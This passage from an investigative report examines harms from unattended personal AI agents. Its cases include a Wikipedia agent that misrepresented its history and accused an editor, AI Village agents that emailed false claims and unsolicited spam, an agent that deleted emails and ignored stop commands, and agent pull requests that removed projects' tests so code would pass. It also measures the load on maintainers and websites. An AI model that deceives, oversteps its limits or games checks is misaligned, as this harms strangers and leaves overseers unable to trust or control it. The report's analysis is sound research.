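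A few days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its public talk page what its purpose was. The agent answered at length and gave its owner's name. When an editor posted the string again, the agent carried on and wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of calling it a "clanker". It also argued that asking who its owner was amounted to an attack on a private individual, though it had just published his name. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page, and the agent moved to its own blog and Moltbook.

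The editor whom the agent had accused searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the owner had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, someone was maintaining the agent during the dispute, even if nobody was reviewing what it wrote. The finding also casts doubt on the agent's claim in the blog post that such strings did not affect it. The Wikipedian notes that the post left out the agent's complaint. The agent also wrote that it had been editing "for weeks", though The Wikipedian places its first edits only days before the block.

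Most press coverage focused on the blogging, including the original report, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Gizmodo concluded from this that the agent had merely performed at its owner's request. That is likely, but "might have" is vague, and Jacobs did not say that he chose the complaints. A general instruction to write could have been enough to prompt them, as with the matplotlib agent, whose owner had told it to blog about its work.

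The articles did little damage. The Wikipedian found one of them, on a project called Long Bets, competent enough to pass a casual review. The main harm was the time volunteers lost investigating and arguing, first over the edits and then over the agent. They had not agreed to check an unapproved bot's work, though Jacobs called the ban an overreaction.

On March 20, Wikipedia adopted a stricter policy that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed it, warned that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (Reporters' Lab, 2026). The debate about agents had begun in mid-February, so the policy was not simply a response to TomWikiAssist.

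A day earlier, editors had reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It then stopped, and Wikipedia blocked it. Nobody has publicly shown who ran it, or that it was an agent.

### The AI Village's thank-you emails

The non-profit Sage has run an experiment called the AI Village since April 2025. It gives a group of agents, each on a different model, their own computers and email accounts and a shared chat, and sets them open-ended goals. They are not personal agents, and staff watch them, but nobody reviewed their emails before they went out, so the project is a useful comparison.

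Before Christmas, four Claude models had tried over two weeks to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote a benefits-eligibility tool and a puzzle game. Most contained false statements, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Most of the addresses were invented, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, replied to decline the tool. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it, and Claude Opus 4.1 later told other organisations that Heifer was deploying it around the world.

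The agents work from memory files that they periodically shorten, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. A fact lost in shortening doesn't explain Opus's error, because Tekofsky found both the rejection and the claim of validation in its memory. GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones. The comparison is weak because the Claude models also often began accurately and drifted from the facts after five to ten emails.

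On December 22 the staff gave the agents a new goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as possible and getting confirmation that each recipient appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, according to the project's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). A Claude model wrote the page's narrative, which carries a warning about inaccuracies, but the staff's instructions appear in full. The instructions encouraged volume. The need for confirmation should have slowed the agents down, but they counted each email as an act of kindness once they had sent it.

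One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the published transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's address. It wrote the message over several sessions, sent it, recorded the act as complete and started looking for the next recipient. Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

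On December 26 Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, banned the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. He soon extended the ban to pull requests and comments on GitHub, and the agents appear to have complied. He acknowledged that the project should probably have acted sooner, when the agents began emailing charities.

The ban was only an instruction to the agents, and Willison first thought that disabling the email accounts would be better. He then realised that agents with full use of a computer could register for free accounts elsewhere. He thought the more basic mistake was letting agents contact real people without human review.

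Supervision helped after the Pike email, as the staff changed the rules within about a day of his complaint. The email also carried the project's name and a notice that an AI had sent it, so Pike and others knew whom to blame. But supervision after sending does not protect the first recipients. The staff had published an account of the earlier emails in November and still let the agents email strangers in December.

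### Incident collections and the missing rate

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI incidents that people submit, mostly from the press. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that generates entries from news articles. Both are useful for finding cases and showing that a type of harm has happened at least once. They do not usually investigate what happened, so an entry is no more reliable than the article behind it, and sometimes less.

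The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes a fake dating profile with a real person's photos to OpenClaw. AFP's story does not support this, and the expert it quoted thought a human was probably responsible. Anyone who used such entries to count harms from autonomous agents would include what was probably one person impersonating another.

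Publicity also determines which cases the collections contain. Kai Gritun happened to email a maintainer who worked for a security company, and Pike and van Rossum are famous among programmers. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent that deleted hundreds of her emails and ignored her commands to stop. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that the software lost her instruction to confirm before acting when it compressed a long conversation. The same fault could remove an instruction to check before contacting strangers, but here it harmed only the owner. The case became news because her job is to make AI systems do what people want, while an agent's dull email to an unknown maintainer gets no such coverage.

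Most of the best-documented OpenClaw cases date from February and March 2026, when the software was new. The problem may have continued after that, since OpenClaw kept growing and reporters may have lost interest in all but the strangest incidents. In August, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covered a claim that an agent had removed someone from a waiting list. The person who lost the place would be a third party, but one hedged report does not establish what happened or what the owner wanted.

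Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate per agent, because nobody knows how many agents are running on their owners' machines. An owner might run several agents, or run one only under close supervision. A rate per agent would also mean little if some agents send one email a month and others send fifty a day.

The AI Village is a rare case in which outsiders know roughly how many emails agents sent. The agents sent hundreds in December, and recipients are known to have complained about three, or less than 2%. Most recipients may not have minded, or most of those who did may have deleted the email without complaining.

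## What pull-request counts show about the load on maintainers

GitHub keeps a public record of pull requests to public projects, including who opened each one, when, and whether a maintainer accepted (merged) it. Researchers and companies have used these records to estimate how much AI-written code open-source projects receive and how much of it they accept. Nobody can make a similar count of the emails that unattended agents send.

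### Cheap to send, slow to review

An agent can copy a project, change some files, write a description and submit a pull request with only a handful of commands, and its owner need not spend any time on it. The maintainer then has to work out whether the problem is real, whether somebody has already fixed it, whether the code does what the description claims, and whether the project wants to maintain it for years. Rejecting a request with reasons takes many of the same steps. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blog post whose author found that rejecting such requests took longer than writing the code.

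Before coding agents, writing a plausible change took time and some knowledge of the project, which limited how many were submitted. In a policy restricting contributions, the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, called this "natural effort-based backpressure" and wrote that agentic programming had eliminated it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents, including this policy.

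### The surge at OpenClaw

The most dramatic figures are for OpenClaw's own repository, which received two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February 2026, according to *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026). Maintainers merged about 48% of requests before the surge and fewer than 9.3% after it. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI agents that review pull requests, including OpenClaw's, so the company gains if readers conclude that people can't keep up. Anyone can check the totals against GitHub's records, but Bathija gives no method for deciding which requests were "low-effort slop".

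If a maintainer spent five minutes on each request, reviewing 3,400 requests a week would take about 283 hours, which is full-time work for seven people. The five minutes is an assumption, since nobody has measured the time. At one minute each, the reviews would still take 57 hours a week. OpenClaw's maintainers probably spend less than five minutes per request, because they use AI tools for part of the reviewing.

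The fall in the merged share is less alarming because the number of merged requests rose, from about one a week (48% of two) to roughly 316 (9.3% of 3,400). Duplicates also lower the share. More than ten people independently tried to add the same search provider, and six fixed the same bug in another one. A project can use only one of ten versions of a feature, so the other nine go unmerged even if they all work. Bathija attributes the duplicates to contributors using the same few coding agents with similar prompts, though a very popular project would attract some duplicates anyway.

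One contributor submitted 106 pull requests in a day, with a median gap of three seconds between them. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost nine hours. Nobody can write or read a code change in three seconds, so a program must have submitted changes that were already finished. The timing doesn't show how many of them the contributor had read beforehand. Josh Lehman, an OpenClaw maintainer, told GitHub that some people with hundreds of requests were running "automated software factories" that mined the project for issues.

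OpenClaw is a poor guide to other projects, because few grow so fast and its maintainers welcome code that people prepare with agents.

### Counts from other projects

Afroz and colleagues looked for a similar change across 294 widely used projects. They forecast each measure for 2025 from its 2023 and 2024 data, then compared the forecast with the actual figures. Pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, about 520 more a week across all the projects, or fewer than two per project. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged was 18% lower than forecast, a difference of about nine percentage points.

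One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and nearly all the rest came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once. The method has no comparison group, so its estimate of AI's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The data end that December, before most of the growth at OpenClaw.

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 requests in 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed close to that level through July.

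Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click account for 42% of the total. Most maintainers who receive bad AI-written code presumably close it without using the word "slop", so the count is a minimum. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may come from the word becoming fashionable.

The largest collection, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), contains 932,791 pull requests made by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories up to August 1, 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Li, Zhang and Hassan identified the agents by special bot accounts, labels and information attached to the code changes. Some agents also put their own name in the name of the branch (the working copy that holds the change), as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*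 (2026) points out.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) analyzed 7,156 requests from this collection, all to projects with at least 100 stars, and found that maintainers had accepted 69.3%, ranging from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for Codex. It gives 68% for Copilot, whereas *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), which uses the same collection, gives 45%, presumably because the two analyses included different requests. Outside the collection, *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study of 567 requests that people made with Claude Code, of which maintainers merged 83.8%, just over half of them without changes.

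| Source | Requests | How the requests were chosen | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathija | OpenClaw's repository after the surge | every request, whoever wrote it | under 9.3% |
| Raskin and colleagues | 1,786 in 76 repositories | a maintainer or bot had marked them as slop | 0.6% |
| *Comparing AI Coding Agents* | 7,156 by five coding agents | traces that the agent left | 69.3% |
| *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* | 567 in 157 projects | made with Claude Code | 83.8% |

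The merge rates differ so much mainly because the senders had different relationships to the projects. Maintainers almost never merge requests they have already called slop, so searching for those requests nearly guaranteed a rate as low as 0.6%. Copilot's requests are hardly unsolicited, since a maintainer assigns it the issue to work on. Many developers also use agents on projects they belong to. A volunteer therefore can't use any of the high rates to judge what to expect from a stranger's agent.

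Comparisons with human code are more informative. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that maintainers of popular projects accept agents' requests less often than people's, and that Claude Code's requests do worse than those the same developers wrote themselves for the same projects. But acceptance also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' requests intended to make software faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of these, compared with 84% at projects that had merged over 90%. Some of that gap must come from how maintainers feel about agents, and some from what the agents had sent before.

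### Whether anyone was watching

Pull-request counts measure how much AI-written code arrives, but seldom whether a person was watching the agent. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that when someone uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the pull request appears under that person's own account. The record is therefore the same whether the developer read every line or left the agent unattended. These three tools account for about 71% of the 33,596 pull requests in the part of the AIDev dataset that researchers use most.

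*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* also found that only 39.7% of these requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Someone may still have looked at the other 60%, because the developer could have checked the code before submitting it or merged it into their own project without writing anything down.

Most of this research fails to identify OpenClaw agents. AIDev's records stop three months before OpenClaw existed. Its method would also miss an agent with an ordinary GitHub account, such as the one that attacked Shambaugh, unless the agent left one of the expected traces. Afroz and colleagues removed only accounts with bot markers in their names, so they would have counted an agent with a human-sounding name as a person. Researchers can't rely on disclosure either. Only 14% of the requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed AI use at the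 start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

A better test needs evidence of how the work was done. Regular activity over several nights suggests a program, as in the matplotlib case. A transcript of the session would show what the person asked for and whether they questioned the result. Steinberger told GitHub that he finds such transcripts from contributors very valuable, though an absent owner's agent could attach one too.

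Public pull-request data may become less useful. GitHub reported more than 17 million agent-opened pull requests a month in June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes, but some developers now review code inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. A project that stops accepting pull requests also drops out of any sample of new ones. If the worst-affected projects close first, the remaining data will understate the problem.

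### AI-written security reports

Maintainers also receive private reports of security flaws, which take longer to assess because a convincing false report can require hours of testing. In March 2026 Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now got hundreds at once. He said each took two to eight hours, so even 100 reports would take at least 200 hours. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* says OpenClaw made the problem worse by letting almost anyone set up an agent to search for flaws and submit them. Robinson's evidence was that many senders could not answer questions about their own reports. That suggests they used AI to find the flaw, but someone who pasted text from a chatbot might also be unable to answer.

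The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and games consoles. From 2019, the project paid a bounty for reports of genuine security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on January 31 to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. According to Axios, he said the reports took a serious mental toll as well as wasting time.

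Reports fell at first, though some slop still reached the new inbox, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, his email to the project's mailing list. In March curl returned to HackerOne, its previous reporting service, but without the payments. By April, slop was no longer a problem, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI, but 15 to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, and more of the rest described real bugs.

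The bounty ended at around the same time as the reporting service changed and better models were released, so the end of the bounty may not explain the trend. Maintainers of about 30 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which suggests that the better models caused it.

The maintainers' workload did not fall when the reports improved. curl received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it once got in two months, according to *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. That is 36 to 144 hours of work by Robinson's estimate. Later that month, *The pressure* (2026) put the rate at four to five times that of 2024. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg describes an almost immediate sense of relief, and time to review features that had been waiting, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

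The pause carried some risk, since attackers can use the same tools and keep working through July. Stenberg thought harm was unlikely but admitted that he could not yet know. In October, curl was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release, including one rated high severity, so the reports were clearly useful. They still added to a volunteer team's workload, though most of the people who sent them had probably meant to help.

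### What the defences cost

Many projects first responded with written rules. An unofficial copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* from November 2025 asked people who used AI to make sure they fully understood their changes. The current guide keeps that requirement and also bars agents from opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting, citing the developers' limited capacity. NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to disclose AI use and be able to explain the code themselves. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills, bans contributions from agents in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because no human remains in the loop.

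A rule like this takes little time to write but a lot to apply. Maintainers can't see whether someone understands a change, so they have to ask, which takes the time the rule was supposed to save. The rule also has no effect until the agent or its owner reads it. Larson (2026) pointed out in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that Matplotlib had a clear policy when the OpenClaw agent's request arrived. Suspicion of AI use also causes harm. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers closed or flagged 117 requests, saying they looked AI-generated. A few contributors protested that they had used no AI, and some of them may have been telling the truth.

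GitHub has added controls that work even if contributors don't read a project's policy. Since February 2026, projects have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once, with exemptions for trusted people (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). A cap would have stopped the contributor who sent OpenClaw 106 pull requests in a day, but it would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, who spread 103 over 95 projects. Later that month, GitHub let projects restrict new issues as well (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026).

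Some projects have stopped accepting code from outsiders. Treude and Baltes report that the web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers and that the repository for OpenAI's Codex accepts no outside code. This reduces the reviewing, but most maintainers started as outsiders whose first change somebody accepted. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) asks whether a project's community can renew itself without outside contributions. Treude and Baltes propose comparing projects that closed with similar ones that stayed open. That would be the right test, but the closures are too recent to show what happens when the current maintainers leave.

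Reputation schemes try to let good contributors through. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, built Vouch, which lets outsiders contribute only after someone trusted has vouched for them. At OpenClaw, Bathija found that maintainers merged 8.2% of requests from first-time contributors and 18.6% from people with more than five requests. A contributor's record is therefore somewhat informative, but most requests from the experienced group still weren't merged.

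An agent can also build up a track record. Vincent Koc, an OpenClaw maintainer, told GitHub that when the project displayed badges showing how many of a contributor's requests it had merged, people began copying other people's requests to earn them. Vouching is harder to fake because a person has to do it, but it puts newcomers who know nobody in the project at a disadvantage. Of the 229 practitioners Afroz and colleagues surveyed, 39% said they were likely to base trust on verified identity or endorsement, compared with 73% for automated tests. Tests take little effort to run, but agents can tamper with them. Raskin and colleagues found requests that had altered or removed a project's automatic checks so that the code would pass.

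### Should maintainers judge only the code?

The agent that attacked Shambaugh argued that he should have judged its code and ignored who sent it. The argument has merit. Code works or fails regardless of who sent it, and people also send careless changes. A project that rejects a sound fix because of its author leaves its users with the bug. Curl's experience supports this view, since its maintainers don't care which AI tool found a flaw as long as the flaw is real. Steinberger told GitHub that with pull requests "nobody cares if you wrote the code or not", but he added that the contributor must have thought about the feature.

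Maintainers reply that they can't judge code without reviewing it, and they lack the time to review it all. At OpenClaw, more than nine in ten pull requests led to no merged code. If a request's source helps predict whether it will fail, screening by source is a reasonable shortcut, just as an editor may stop reading unsolicited manuscripts. This argument depends on the quality of agents' requests. If they became as reliable as those of experienced contributors, the argument would justify limiting the number of requests but not banning agents.

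The argument for keeping agents off beginner issues, like the one Shambaugh had reserved for newcomers, applies even when their code is good. silx's *Policy on generative AI*, from a Python project that follows NumPy's rules, forbids AI on easy issues because their value is that people learn by doing them. Even a perfect solution from an agent would use up the issue without preparing anyone for a harder one. Reviewing a beginner's mistakes is also part of that training. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to enjoy it but now felt that they were "doing free work for robots".

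Contributors who use AI to learn are a harder case. OpenClaw merged some requests from first-time contributors who were not developers and who wrote the change with an agent, then finished it with a maintainer's help. A ban on unattended agents need not exclude them, because they are there to answer questions and learn from the review. The ban would do more harm where an agent finds a serious flaw that no maintainer knew about, but even then the agent's owner could read the report, check that the flaw exists and send the report under their own name.

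## What traffic logs show about the load on websites

Website operators pay for the computing and bandwidth behind every page, even when the visitor is a program. The evidence that personal agents harm these operators is much weaker than the evidence that they harm maintainers through pull requests, despite news stories about AI agents overwhelming the web. Nobody appears to have published a well-documented case of one identified owner's personal agent taking a website down. Documenting one would require the site's logs from the outage, and either the agent's transcript or its owner's admission that the agent sent the requests.

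### Outages and runaway agents

Automated traffic does take websites offline. In *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It*, Linares describes how openDemocracy, the news site where he works, repeatedly went offline over several weeks, which he attributes partly to bots from AI companies. A similar attack slowed Naked Capitalism, a blog that reprinted his article, until several writers could not post, and its technician thought AI scraping was highly probable. Grant Slater, a developer at the online map OpenStreetMap, told Linares "we assume" that the bots hitting his project collect training data. All three were making informed guesses about who sent the traffic, and none blamed personal agents.

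In the closest case to a runaway personal agent, a small company overloaded its own account with a model provider. Ncube Labs' *From 429s to Guardrails* describes how the company turned on heartbeats, OpenClaw's regular wake-ups, for about two dozen agents, and a settings change sent more of their background work to Anthropic's models. Many of the agents shared one access key, so their requests counted against a single limit. When Anthropic's servers began refusing requests, the agents retried, which made the bursts worse. The company fixed the problem by cutting back the heartbeats and sending them elsewhere. Anthropic limits what each customer can send, but a small website without such a limit would have had to handle the whole burst.

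Other owners describe waste on a smaller scale. Plant logged about 2,016 wake-ups of his agent over two weeks, and it found nothing to do in roughly 1,800 of them. Each wake-up still called his email, calendar and task tools. That came to about 430 calls a day, a trivial load for any large service. In Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, an agent treated an empty configuration file as permission to decide for itself what to do and ran overnight for 2 hours 36 minutes. The agent's operator paid the $1.29 bill.

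A single agent that reads pages one at a time can't put much load on a website, because the model has to respond between pages. If each page took five seconds and the agent never stopped, it would load 17,280 pages a day, which an ordinary site can serve. An agent could do more damage by writing a script that loads pages without waiting for the model, and agents have exhausted a server's resources in laboratory tests. But the script's requests would normally come from one internet address, which the site's operator can block.

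This may be why no case has come to light of an unattended personal agent overloading a website, but that is weak evidence that it never happens. An operator who blocks a troublesome address has little reason to find out what was behind it, and the owner of an agent that overloaded a small site overnight may never hear about it.

### Crawlers, scrapers and personal agents

Press accounts tend to combine several kinds of automated traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that AI agent traffic grew by nearly 8,000%, and that several security firms agree bots now outnumber humans online but struggle to say when that happened. Growth rates this large are easy to reach from a small base. Akamai, which also sells protection against bots, put the growth of AI bots at 300% in a year in *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025), but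 they made up only about 1% of all bot traffic on its network. Neither growth figure measures how much of the traffic came from agents that belong to individuals.

| Visitor | Who wants the pages | Likely pattern in a site's log |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler collecting training data | an AI company or its supplier | many different pages, reached by following links across the site |
| Scraper that someone runs with agent software | a person or business after particular data, such as prices | the same type of page in bulk, often from many addresses |
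| Unattended personal agent | one owner, who may have forgotten the task | a few pages at regular intervals, or one page over and over after an error |

A site operator would first look at the user agent, the text a program sends with each request to identify itself. Many companies' crawlers include their own name in it. By default, OpenClaw's built-in page loader sends a user agent resembling the Chrome browser's, according to OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, so in the log it looks like a person using a browser.

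The internet address is little better as a clue. Slater explained that scrapers often route their traffic through home connections, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary users. A personal agent on its owner's computer uses the owner's own home connection. If the owner rents a server instead, the agent's address looks like those of many other programs in the same data centre.

A visit every half hour through the night suggests a schedule, but so few visits rarely give anyone a reason to check. Repeated loading of one page is easier to notice, though either a careless scraper or an agent stuck in a loop could cause it. A Naked Capitalism reader who signs as fjallstrom described AI bots repeatedly loading a site's login page, and doubted that anyone had aimed them at it. The site blocked the bots by markers they had left, which ended the problem without showing whose they were.

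Even a perfect log could not always distinguish a deliberate scraper from a personal agent, because the difference can lie in what the owner asked for. If an OpenClaw agent loads a shop's price list every hour, its owner may have ordered that, or may have asked for help buying a bicycle last month and forgotten about it. The shop receives the same requests either way. Akamai's categories are training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers that load a page to fulfil a specific user request. An agent that checks a page without a specific user request doesn't fit any of them well.

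### What HUMAN Security and DataDome measured

Two companies have published measurements of traffic from OpenClaw in particular, and both sell protection against bots.

HUMAN Security's *OpenClaw in the wild* (2026) examines requests from February 1 to 10, 2026, grouped by the internet address that sent them. Each address had a publicly reachable OpenClaw gateway, the program that runs continuously and wakes the agent. Some addresses were sending attacks at high speed, and HUMAN Security says it blocked most of that traffic. In several cases, the requests seemed designed to make a news site's visitors appear to come from social media. One machine was probing websites for weak points.

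HUMAN Security has "high confidence" that browser automation controlled by OpenClaw produced most of this traffic, because the behaviour was consistent and looked automated. It rightly acknowledges that it can't attribute every request to an agent acting alone. A regular pattern can't show who wanted the requests, which was also true in the matplotlib case, and other programs on the same machine would share its address. A person seems to have ordered the faked social media visits, because an agent left to itself has no obvious reason to inflate a news site's figures.

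For *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet*, DataDome used internet-scanning services to find servers with a technical fingerprint typical of OpenClaw, then looked for them in its customers' traffic. Most of the servers were on cheap cloud hosting, and travel and retail sites received the most traffic from them. DataDome blames criminals who hijacked badly secured agents and used them to copy prices and product listings. If so, the owners were at fault for leaving open servers running, and the agents' own decisions had little to do with the harm.

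DataDome calls scraping the dominant purpose but also estimates that about half of all requests were scanning for security flaws. Since it also found attempts to take over accounts and commit payment fraud, scraping can't have made up more than half of the requests. DataDome also doesn't explain how it could tell a hijacked agent from one that a scraper had installed. It points out that a new OpenClaw server is cheap and quick to set up, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a disposable machine, so scrapers may have set up some of the "hijacked" servers themselves.

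DataDome found that the traffic closely resembled conventional bot activity, and that a significant share of the addresses already appeared in databases of known threats. Cheap rented servers change hands, so an address could have been listed before OpenClaw used it. Either way, it would be hard to show that OpenClaw made much difference to the websites, because older scraping tools might have sent them the same requests.

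Both samples are skewed towards badly run agents. An exposed gateway is usually a sign of a careless owner, and an agent whose owner followed the security advice would not appear in a search for exposed ones. Neither company gives the total number of requests or reports that any website went down, so nobody can use their figures to estimate the load from a typical personal agent. The figures do show that some machines running OpenClaw sent abusive traffic in early 2026. The companies' interest in selling protection doesn't cast doubt on that finding, but it is a reason to be wary of HUMAN Security's claim that OpenClaw lets almost anyone carry out attacks, which its data do not test.

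### When thousands of agents wake together

Personal agents could overload a site even if no single owner does anything unusual. If 5,000 people each have an agent that loads the same page every 30 minutes, the site receives 240,000 requests a day, or 2.8 a second on average. A modest server can handle that if the requests arrive evenly. But if all the agents run on the hour and half hour, the server receives 5,000 requests almost at once and can fail.

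Weather services are a plausible target. A copy of OpenClaw's weather add-on, Playbooks' *weather skill*, directs agents to two free services, wttr.in and Open-Meteo. According to its project page, wttr.in was already handling tens of millions of queries a day before OpenClaw existed. At 20 million a day, it would average about 230 a second. The 240,000 requests would add only about 1% to its daily traffic, but 5,000 requests in one second would be more than 20 times its average rate. This spike is hypothetical, and neither service seems to have reported one.

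Heartbeats probably don't line up like this across owners, because OpenClaw schedules them at an interval, not by the clock, and owners start their machines at different times. A user's feature request, reposted by SynapseAI, describes agents on one installation all waking together after a restart, which suggests that the interval was counted from the restart.

Cron jobs, which run at set times, carry more risk because developers tend to pick midnight or the start of an hour, which concentrates the load on servers, according to GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*. Its remedy is to scatter the start times automatically. OpenClaw spreads jobs that recur on the hour over a window of up to five minutes to reduce spikes across many installations, according to an April 2026 copy of its *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*. Spread over five minutes, the 5,000 requests would arrive at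 about 17 a second.

But jobs set for a fixed hour, such as seven in the morning, run at exactly that time unless the owner adds a delay. The documentation's example of a daily job is a "Morning brief" at seven o'clock in Los Angeles. Many owners must want the same thing at the same hour, and a morning summary is likely to include the weather. Each agent has to call its model before it loads a page, and those calls take varying amounts of time. If that spread the 5,000 requests over ten seconds, the site would still receive 500 a second.

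Limiting requests per address can't stop this crowd, because each agent sends only one. Serving a stored copy of the page works much better, since every agent requests the same page. OpenClaw's page loader also keeps a copy of each page for 15 minutes, so a looping agent that uses it loads the same page from the site at most about four times an hour. The copy expires before an agent on a 30-minute schedule runs again, and agents with different owners don't share copies.

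### The courtesies expected of automated visitors

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group usually known as the EFF, has set out what it expects of programs that visit websites in bulk:

- follow the site's robots.txt, a file that states which pages automated visitors may load, how fast they may go, or whether they should stay away
- send a user agent that identifies the operator, the purpose and a means of contact
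- give site operators a way to ask the visitor to slow down, skip pages or stop

The EFF wrote this for companies that run scrapers, and OpenClaw's defaults meet little of it. The default label resembles Chrome's and names no operator or contact. Owners can replace it in the settings, but only if they know it exists and care enough to change it. The documentation for the page loader doesn't mention robots.txt. When the loader can't extract a page's text, it can pass the request to an outside service that advertises a way around bot blocking. Depending on the prompt, an agent may still follow robots.txt if its model reads the file or its owner tells it to.

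Hosted assistants can do better at identifying themselves to websites and following their rules. When Anthropic let its Claude chatbot open links that users paste into a chat, Willison found that the requests included the name Claude-User and an Anthropic contact address, and that they appeared to obey robots.txt. Anthropic can set this up once for all users and give a company address. A personal agent's owner may not want to send their own email address to every site the agent visits. The documentation for a web library from Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, recommends a role-based address for this reason. An individual could create a separate email address for the agent.

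When a recurring job fails, OpenClaw waits 30 seconds before trying again, then a minute, and eventually an hour. This delay applies to the job as a whole. If a website refuses one request during a run, the refusal presumably goes back to the model as a tool result, and the model decides whether to try again. OpenClaw's standard instructions include recovering from weak results, which does not discourage repeated requests to a struggling server. OpenClaw also limits how often outside events can wake the agent, but not how many pages the agent loads once awake.

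It is debatable whether personal agents should have to follow robots.txt at all. An agent that opens one page because its owner has just asked a question is doing much the same job as a web browser, and browsers ignore the file. A blind user who relies on an agent to read websites would have good reason to object if a rule meant for crawlers shut them out. But the case for following the site's instructions is about as strong for an agent that runs on a schedule as it is for a crawler, because the pages it loads may go unread and the visits continue until somebody remembers to cancel them.

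If an agent provides a contact address for its owner, a site operator might end the trouble with one email. Without an address, the operator can only block the agent, and anyone considering a legal claim must first find out who owns it.

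## Whether the choice of model mattered

The owner of a personal agent chooses its backend model. If agents attack people when running on some models but not others, owners could prevent much of the harm by choosing carefully, and the companies that train the worse models would share the blame. If the model makes little difference, the owner's instructions matter more.

There are three rival explanations for why one agent harms strangers and another doesn't. The first is training, since developers train some models to refuse hostile or reckless actions more reliably than others. The second is the scaffold, meaning everything around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and schedule. The third is the provider's ability to monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. Each implies something different about hosted and self-hosted models.

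| Explanation | Prediction for hosted models | Prediction for self-hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | harm varies from model to model, even with the same scaffold | the same weights do as much harm as they do on a provider's servers |
| Scaffold | harm varies with the owner's setup, whatever the model | the same |
| Provider's power | less harm, because a company can refuse requests or close the account | more harm, even with the same weights |

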